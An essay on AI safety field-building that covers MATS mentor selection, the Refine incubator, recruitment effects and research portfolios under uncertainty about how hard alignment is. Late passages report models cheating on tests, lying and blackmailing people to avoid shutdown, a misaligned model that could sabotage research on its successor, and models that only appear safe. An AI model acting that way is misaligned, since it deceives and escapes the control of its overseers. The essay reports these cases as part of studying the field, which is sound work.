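Many newcomers apply to a programme and choose a topic from those its mentors offer, rather than from the whole range of possibilities. One of the largest programmes is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. By 2026 MATS had 527 alumni, and 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. Its choice of mentors therefore affects what a good part of the field works on later.

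MATS describes its selection as a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, the advisers rate would-be mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose the specific project. For the cohort that began in January 2025, 12 advisers rated 87 would-be mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows when the programme had room for about 80. MATS generally accepted mentors whose ratings averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also took some who scored between 5 and 7 in order to make the research more varied.

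This process could easily favour familiar ideas. Most of the 12 advisers worked in several fields. Six worked on interpretability and six on control or on attacking systems to find their weaknesses, but only one worked on agent foundations. Someone with a research agenda that few advisers understand might struggle to get an average rating of 7. MATS tried to correct for this by paying special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas.

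Based on the numbers by track, selection seems to have done little to narrow the range, at least at this coarse level. The last row gives the entropy measure for each column.

| Track | Would-be mentors | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
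| Effective number of tracks | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

With five tracks, the effective number cannot exceed 5, so the fellows were spread almost as evenly as possible. But the tracks are broad. "AI agency" covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and how systems could learn human values, so two cohorts with the same numbers in each track could differ greatly in how many distinct ideas they pursued.

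A programme can also redirect people quickly. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of fellows' presentations at MATS featured interpretability. A year later, MATS deliberately cut interpretability's share and expanded evaluations and oversight. It accepted 29% of applicants to mentor interpretability, compared with 61% in oversight and control, and only 23% of fellows ended up with an interpretability mentor. The 52% and 23% aren't strictly comparable, because a presentation can feature interpretability without that being its author's track. Still, MATS could make this change through its choice of mentors, without anyone becoming less anxious or more willing to take risks.

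MATS has since grown, and its number of mentors has grown faster than its number of fellows. In the January 2025 cohort there were about two fellows per mentor. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows and 57 mentors for the next cohort, and MATS (2026) reports 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors for the winter of 2026. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives a planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Many mentors share agendas, especially those who work at the same company, so newcomers have fewer agendas to choose from than the number of mentors suggests.

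How much say fellows have in their research varies between mentors. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven broad tracks, including new ones on biosecurity and on founding organisations, and compares applying to mentors with "applying to PhD supervisors". In one defensive cybersecurity group, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. In the Anthropic group, researchers pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Fellows there can also pitch their own projects. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, including to pursue ideas the mentor hasn't considered.

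So a fellow's work on a standard topic is weak evidence that fear narrowed their ideas. The fellow might have had five bold ideas in the first week and then picked the best project on offer. To detect whether alarm narrows ideas inside such a programme, a researcher would have to ask fellows for their own ideas before the mentors pitch projects, then compare those ideas with what the fellows ended up working on.

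The terms are also less harsh than those in Ederer and Manso's experiment, where the threat of early termination stopped people from exploring. MATS accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding. This gives most of them time to recover from a failed start, although they have to show promise in the first ten weeks or so to get the extension.

### An incubator for people with new agendas

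Adam Shimi, who argued for productive mistakes, tried to build a programme that would not assign research topics. The programme, Refine, ran from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Shimi wanted more "conceptual" researchers, meaning people who propose solutions or clarify the basic ideas rather than run experiments on existing questions.

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi blamed the shortage of varied approaches mainly on mentorship. Nearly every programme for conceptual alignment researchers relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers absorbed the mentors' assumptions about what the problem is. This made it hard for them to explore very different approaches. Shimi also thought that false beliefs about entry requirements put people off, such as that they must first master advanced mathematics or read all the earlier work.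 Newcomers who set out alone got almost no feedback.

Fear isn't on this list, though Shimi did worry about the anxiety of constant evaluation, which he called "corrosive". He planned to judge people when selecting them and after the programme, but not while they were working.

Refine paid five participants to attend in person for three months, first in France and then in London. None was British or American. Two had engaged deeply with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers can know anything about alignment. For the remaining ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and failings with Shimi, and then developed it or wrote up why it was a dead end. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor who could see merits and flaws in many approaches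 without promoting one.

The programme failed by its own standard. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi reported that none of the five participants had produced a radically different agenda. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not far from established approaches. A third was still developing a research bet. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help build the field, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly. The participants had also published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

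Shimi's main explanation was recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), so the applicants were alike in many ways. He had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Conjecture reported that the PIBBSS fellowship also had trouble attracting social scientists, even though it recruited a more varied group.

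Shimi also regretted not starting with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding as many flaws as possible in models of alignment. He thought participants would have developed a deep understanding sooner, and mentors could then have spent their time improving ideas instead of translating them into terms relevant to the problem. This gives some support to showing newcomers the objections early, and it comes from someone who had set out to protect unusual ideas. But it is one person's reflection on one cohort, and nobody tried the alternative.

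Five people are too few to show that the method doesn't work. Even if each participant had an extraordinary 20% chance of founding a radically new agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). Three months is also a short time to found one.

Shimi ended the programme after one cohort for several reasons. Training people properly to find new directions would have taken more effort, and other programmes had grown in the meantime. He had also come to doubt that goal, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else. He preferred to work on that question himself.

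A mentor-led programme could produce more new agendas than an incubator simply because it is larger. If one in twenty MATS alumni eventually founded a new line of research, that would be about 26 people. After Refine ended, a commenter asked whether anyone had statistics on how many conceptual researchers such programmes produce, and Shimi didn't know of any.

### Staying close to an adviser

Shimi's diagnosis assumes that inheriting a mentor's topic is bad for originality, but evidence from biomedicine is less worrying. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues followed 11,289 new faculty members who had trained in the laboratories of 5,632 advisers at American universities between 1985 and 2009. They measured how much each person's research overlapped with their adviser's, then looked at the person's first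 ten years as an independent scientist.

Scientists who stayed closer to their adviser's topics were more likely to win a major government grant, published more papers and received more citations. Their work was no less disruptive. (A paper is disruptive, roughly, if later researchers cite it instead of the earlier work it built on.) Ding and colleagues think these scientists did better mainly because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working beside an expert and can't easily get from reading. An adviser's reputation seemed to matter less.

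The citation result may be less solid than the funding result. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 15,271 scientists, Ding and colleagues found only weak evidence that overlap was associated with greater scientific impact. They found no evidence in that version either that overlap was related to disruptiveness.

*Exaptation* (2024), another study of academic careers, found that researchers whose topics diverged moderately from their mentor's had the greatest long-term impact, while those who stayed very close or moved very far had less. Those who outperformed their mentors tended to work on topics the mentor had touched on but didn't dominate, while also exploring new ones. Impact was lower among researchers who wrote more papers with their mentor and higher among those who worked with the mentor's former collaborators.

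Neither study randomly assigned anyone to a topic. Talented students may find it easier to get a place with an adviser whose interests match theirs. Ding and colleagues also included only people who became faculty members, which leaves out anyone whose unusual project ended their career before that. If there were many such people, independence would look safer in the study than it is. If grant reviewers prefer familiar topics, the surviving researchers' better funding could partly reflect that preference rather than better science.

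In biomedicine, mentors can also teach methods that work, such as how to culture cells. If MIRI is right that today's alignment methods won't carry over to much more capable systems, alignment mentors may be teaching skills for the wrong task. Learning from a mentor would still have some value, because skill at running careful experiments on models would be useful under most views of the problem.

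The studies measured individual careers, and individuals can succeed while the field narrows. Suppose 40 mentors each have a different agenda and train two fellows each. If every fellow copies their mentor exactly, the effective number of agendas remains 40. If 20 of the mentors instead share one agenda and the other 20 each have their own, 40 fellows work on the shared agenda and two on each of the others, so the effective number is about 9. Fellows copy their mentors exactly in both cases, so the difference comes from the variety of the mentors' agendas.

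### Who the message attracts

An alarming message can change the ideas available to a field just by changing who joins it. Suppose a course recruits from machine-learning engineers, mathematicians, security specialists and social scientists, and each group mostly proposes its own kind of idea. A calm advertisement brings in ten people from each group, so the effective number of groups is 4. An alarming one brings in 25 mathematicians, 10 engineers, 4 security specialists and 1 social scientist. The effective number falls to 2.6, even though the advertisement didn't change how any recruit thinks.

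The number of people matters as well as the proportions. If the alarming version attracted three times as many people in the same proportions, the effective number would still be 2.6, but there would be 12 security specialists instead of 10, and more mathematicians and engineers. Only the number of social scientists would fall. An organiser who wants enough people working on each kind of idea might prefer the alarming advertisement, provided that somebody else recruited social scientists.

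Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying AI safety closely to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it from other directions. They reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found a wide range of practical work on current systems, including interpretability and robustness against deliberate attempts to fool them. This makes it plausible that many potential contributors don't need a warning about extinction to get started. The review doesn't show how many potential contributors such warnings have put off, because it didn't examine the decisions of people who stayed away.

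In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how a message could keep attracting similar people. They examined online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now) and the study of existential risk were foundational to all of these. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might find the field through a forum, get career advice from its members and then enter a competition whose organisers share the same assumptions. Refine's recruitment fits that account well. But Ahmed and colleagues did not compare the variety of ideas inside this culture with the variety elsewhere.

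Vael Gates's pilot with 28 machine-learning researchers gives more direct evidence about who might respond. They tended to prefer readings that were more technical, less philosophical, and written by and for machine-learning researchers. Some disliked an emphasis on fears. A course that opens with extinction may therefore lose some of the people best able to run experiments. The pilot doesn't show how many, because people who rate a reading poorly may still join, and 28 people can't represent the whole profession.

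Stressing the stakes can also draw people into the field. Two readers of Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity said it had convinced them to try working on alignment, and a calm technical introduction might not have. A physicist or a lawyer may have no reason to leave a good career for an ordinary engineering problem. Such people would join because of the stakes, and their arrival would make the field more varied.

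Who joins the field seems to affect its opinions. In AE Studio's survey, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. The women were more likely to think alignment should draw on more disciplines, and slightly less likely to see it as a matter of control rather than coexistence. These differences are tentative because the sample included only a dozen or so women. Many engineering fields have a similar imbalance, so there is no reason to blame this one on warnings about extinction. But the differences in opinion illustrate how recruiting different people could add ideas without changing how anyone thinks.

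Randomising twice would separate alarm's effect on who joins from its effect on how they think. Organisers could randomly send a calm advertisement to some universities and an alarming one to others. They could then randomly give half of each group of recruits a calm introduction and the other half an alarming one, and ask everyone for ideas. If recruits from the alarming advertisement proposed fewer kinds of ideas whichever introduction they read, selection would be the cause. If recruits given the alarming introduction proposed fewer kinds, alarm would be changing how people think. Most comparisons of existing researchers mix the two effects, because those researchers chose to join after hearing the message and have kept hearing it since.

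### Asking an AI for ideas

Newcomers who ask an AI what to work on may also end up with similar ideas, however they feel about the risk. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) found that people who used ChatGPT produced ideas more alike than those of people who worked without it. The 2026 comparison of AI-generated research ideas with human papers is consistent with this. Each person may still get a suggestion that is new to them, so the loss of variety shows only when the whole group's ideas are compared. Newcomers could preserve their initial variety by writing down their own ideas before consulting a model. The missing experiment on calm and alarming introductions would need to have participants do this too, or record who used AI. If frightened participants used a chatbot more often than calm ones, their ideas could converge even though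 fear had not affected their own imagination.

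## When difficulty is a good reason to concentrate

Fear, career pressure, mentors and recruitment can all narrow a field whether or not the abandoned ideas were good, but some ideas should be abandoned. If alignment is hard in specific ways, many proposals can't work, and newcomers who don't know this may spend years on them. In that case, stressing the difficulty would improve the search for workable ideas.

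### Plans that miss the hard part

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, makes this case by reviewing about fifteen research plans. He mostly asks whether each plan, even if it succeeded, would help with the part of the problem he expects to be fatal.

Soares calls that part the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly start to carry over to many new kinds of task but the goals it learned in training don't. He compares this to human evolution. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough.

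Soares thinks many plans take a solution for granted. One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to make a very capable system keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and that truth is harder to define than diamond. Another plan is to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares expects the second system to lose track just when the first develops new concepts. A third plan is to divide the work among many narrow AI services, which he thinks avoids the problem rather than solving it.

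He counts about three approaches that work on some piece of the hard part, all with MIRI's support. One or two more, including Wentworth's work on the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts, might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. Another two might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the main problem. At least nine assume the main problem away or try to avoid it.

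This argument doesn't require alignment to be extraordinarily hard. In an earlier essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says it is "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he thinks the problem is that hard. He thinks it is of normal difficulty but that very few people are working on it, so he predicts "death by problem not assailed".

Soares wants researchers to concentrate on one problem but attack it in many different ways, rather than all join the approaches he likes best. He expects Wentworth's agenda to fail, but says he would start to think the odds were good if people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas of that kind. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%.

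### What his critics replied

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on the truthfulness proposal, replied that he had never meant it to solve the hard part. He hoped it would leave society better able to handle hard problems and attract talented people who weren't otherwise thinking about alignment. He said he couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and that people who work on it too early may produce work that misses the point. He preferred to build up knowledge around it and return to it occasionally. Still, he agreed that more people should aim at the central problems, and wanted many others to spend at least a little time trying to understand them.

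Christiano thought Soares was relying on a rough intuition about where the difficulty lies. He would rather try to solve the hardest difficulties anyone can describe concretely, and not become too pessimistic about a direction until it is clear where it gets stuck. He said he might agree with Soares about the sharp left turn if people had tried many plausible approaches and they had all failed because of it. Another reader objected that describing the problem concretely may itself be the hard part, but largely accepted Christiano's explanation of what he meant by "concrete".

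Richard Ngo, one of the researchers whose views Soares had simplified, gave Soares's picture roughly a 20% chance of being right. That much chance of a fatal problem that few people are working on is a strong reason for more people to work on it, but only a weak reason for everyone to drop the nine or more plans that don't address it.

Soares also wrote most of the other side's lines himself and warned readers that he might be making people's ideas sound stupider than they were. A newcomer who read only his essay could therefore reject a plan without seeing its best version.

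### Ten approaches that fail together

A field gains less from variety when its approaches would fail for the same reason. In the earlier example of researchers following their curiosity, ten independent ideas, each with a 5% chance of working, gave about a 40% chance that at least one would work.

Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, such as that methods that align today's models will also align much more capable ones. The assumption has a 10% chance of being true, and if it is, each approach works half the time. Each approach still has a 5% chance overall (0.1 × 0.5), but the chance that at least one works is only

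0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 10%

Adding more approaches of this kind cannot raise the total chance of success above 10%, because they all fail if the assumption is false. The first three bring it to 8.75%, so the other seven add only about 1.2 percentage points. The table shows what happens if the ten approaches instead rely on several independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true.

| Assumptions | Approaches relying on each | Chance that at least one approach works |
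|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 5 | 18% |
| 5 | 2 | 32% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% |

A rater who counted each approach as a separate family would record ten kinds of idea in each row. Raters could measure the variety that protects a field from failure only if they grouped proposals by what must be true for them to work.

A newcomer who added an eleventh approach that relied on the shared assumption would raise the field's chance of success by about 0.005 percentage points. An approach with only a 1% chance of working would add about 0.9 points if it didn't need the assumption. If the assumption were 90% likely to be true, that same approach would add only 0.1 points. Convincing people that a popular assumption is doubtful therefore gives them a good reason to try stranger ideas.

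### When joining forces wins

It can still be better for several teams to work on one approach if they help each other enough. Suppose a team working alone gives its approach a chance q of success. Putting n teams on one approach is better than spreading them over n independent ones if it raises that approach's chance above

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With ten teams and a q of 5%, the combined effort would have to raise the chance from 5% to more than 40%. The teams could also split into several groups. The next table assumes that an approach has a 12% chance with two teams, 30% with five and 45% with ten.

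| How ten teams divide up | Chance for each approach | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Ten approaches, one team each | 5% | 40% |
| Five approaches, two teams each | 12% | 47% |
| Two approaches, five teams each | 30% | 51% |
| One approach, ten teams | 45% | 45% |

In this case, the best plan is to form two groups. The field does better pursuing two approaches than ten, even though nobody has shown that the other eight are bad.

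Some alignment work is of this sort. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some safety methods, including debate between AI systems, only work on large models. Few small teams can afford to train one. However, Anthropic sells access to large models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

### Acting as if the problem were easy

Someone who hears a bleak message may repeat the habit Raemon saw in the puzzle workshop and assume that alignment is easy because nothing would help otherwise. Card players call this "playing to your outs", which means that a player who can win only by drawing one particular card plays as if that card is coming.

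The LessWrong post *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* compares planning for hard alignment with planning for easy alignment by multiplying the probability of each case by how much a researcher could achieve in it. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment is 80% likely to be hard. One project would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points if alignment is hard, and another would raise it by 0.1 points if alignment is easy. The first project is worth 0.008 points on average (0.8 × 0.01) and the second 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1), so the researcher should plan for the easy case, even though it is less likely.

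But if alignment is easy, companies may solve it without this researcher. *Understanding how hard alignment is*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that public pressure, early accidents and worried employees would then probably push companies to do much of the necessary work. If the second project would add only 0.02 points if alignment is easy, it is worth 0.004 points on average, and the first project is the better choice.

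The LessWrong post concludes that its author should keep working on a plan for the case where alignment is hard, because that case is likely enough and the plan is workable enough. Yudkowsky objects more generally that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world with less than a 3% chance of existing.

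Some efforts may also help even if alignment is hard. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. He thinks the risk depends a lot on how hard people try.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish recommends the card players' attitude but rejects betting everything on one unlikely scheme. Ladish thinks playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for them, which would widen the search.

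Some commenters on the LessWrong post thought its picture of hard alignment was mistaken. One pointed to a technique for building human preferences into a language model from the start of its training. Another thought this was promising but doubted that it would settle what happens when further training turns the model into an agent. The first commenter thinks alignment is probably easy, so for them, working on easy alignment isn't a desperate bet. You can't tell from a list of people's projects whether they are making a desperate bet or think the problem is probably easy.

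### Anthropic's plan for three levels of difficulty

A large organisation doesn't have to plan for only one level of difficulty. In 2023, Anthropic said that developing safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible, and it matched different work to different levels of difficulty.

| Scenario | What would be true | Work that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely enough | Reducing misuse and disruption to society |
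| Intermediate, easier end | Existing methods need a lot of improvement | Improving them step by step |
| Intermediate, harder end | Safety requires deeper understanding of models | Interpretability |
| Pessimistic | People can't control systems much more capable than themselves | Showing that safety methods fail, and raising the alarm |

Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic cases might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed. A model that passes every test could be safe or just good at appearing safe. Anthropic made its "big, risky bet" on interpretability partly because that research might distinguish the two.

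The plan covers several levels of difficulty, but much of it relies on experiments with current models. If those experiments reveal little about far more capable systems, several parts of the plan could fail together. Anthropic accepted that some dangers might appear only in very advanced AI, but still expected experimental research to be the most useful.

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which began as an internal document at the company, describes how the evidence has since changed. Hubinger thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned, but that researchers haven't yet met the main reasons to expect alignment to be hard. People can still check most of what models do, and the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to spot.

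In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe at 5–10% from a model's initial training on text, 10–15% from later training that accidentally favours a misaligned personality, and 20–25% from training models to pursue long-term goals in the world. By late 2025 he had lowered the first estimate, already the smallest of the three, to 1–5%. He gave no new figures for the others and still considered the third danger the most worrying. If the three dangers are independent and the last two estimates haven't changed, the midpoints of his ranges imply that the total chance of catastrophe fell only from about 37% to 34%.

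Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more hopeful. Leike had become nervous in early 2025, when models from several companies were cheating on tests and lying, but by January 2026 he was more optimistic than ever. Anthropic's models had improved markedly within six months on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too. Simple changes to training had almost eliminated some behaviours, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

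But Leike also wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what models produced. He said that aligning systems whose actions people can't understand is an unsolved problem. His plan is to build an AI that does alignment research as well as people do, and that people can trust to do the rest.

A commenter on his essay warned that many copies of one model would make the same errors of judgement, whereas independent groups of human scientists can catch each other's mistakes. In terms of the earlier calculation, a thousand AI researchers could all rely on the same assumption.

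Leike and Hubinger both think that current models are fairly well aligned, that the hardest part lies ahead, and that AI should do much of the research. But a newcomer who read only Hubinger's title would expect a harder problem than one who read only Leike's subtitle, "But it increasingly looks solvable".

### How much informed people disagree

*Understanding how hard alignment is* tries to put different views on one scale, which it calls the alignment tax:

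alignment tax = years to build AGI if people wait until they are over 95% confident it is safe ÷ years to build AGI as things stand

If AGI would otherwise take ten years, a tax of 1.2 would add two years and a tax of 2 would add ten. The essay estimates that the views of some machine-learning researchers imply a tax of about 1, those of leading companies 1.1 to 1.5, and those of many people at MIRI 2 or more. These are one writer's estimates of what others believe, but they show how widely informed people can disagree.

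The essay attributes this range to a lack of direct evidence, and argues that both Yudkowsky and most leading companies are overconfident. It proposes more research on how difficult alignment is. Researchers would turn each side's intuitions into predictions about weaker systems, then try to produce the predicted failures. A commenter agreed that success with easy problems, such as getting chatbots to say nice things, might reveal little about the hard ones.

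The replies to Hubinger raise questions that such research might need to settle. One reader argued that developers can learn from many failures, and that each aligned model can help supervise a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but he worried that a misaligned model could sabotage the research used to train its successor, and that the gap between successive models would grow. Another participant argued that, on some measures, this gap was staying about the same.

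Even the most pessimistic writers leave some room for doubt. According to Phi/AI's *How metaphysical beliefs shape critical aspects of AI*, Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally, but do not put the probability at 100%.

### What overconfidence costs in either direction

Suppose ten teams are working on ten independent approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, when a critic argues that seven of the approaches can't work. Those seven teams could continue, or each could switch to a new independent approach with a 3% chance. Continuing gives the field a 40% chance of success if the critic is wrong and 14% if the critic is right. Switching gives it a 31% chance either way, so switching is better only if the critic is more than about 36% likely to be right.

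If the evidence gives the critic a 20% chance of being right, but the message sounds nearly certain, the seven teams will switch. The field's chance of success will then be 31%, instead of 35% if they had stayed. If the teams are so discouraged that they leave the field, its chance of success will fall to 14%.

False reassurance can also do harm. If the critic is 80% likely to be right but everyone says the objections are outdated, the teams will stay, and the field's chance of success will be 19% instead of 31%. The teams will also have no reason to look for new approaches.

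A course can reduce both risks by giving a range of estimates with each objection and saying which approaches that objection would rule out. BlueDot partly does this by pairing *AGI Ruin* with Christiano's reply.
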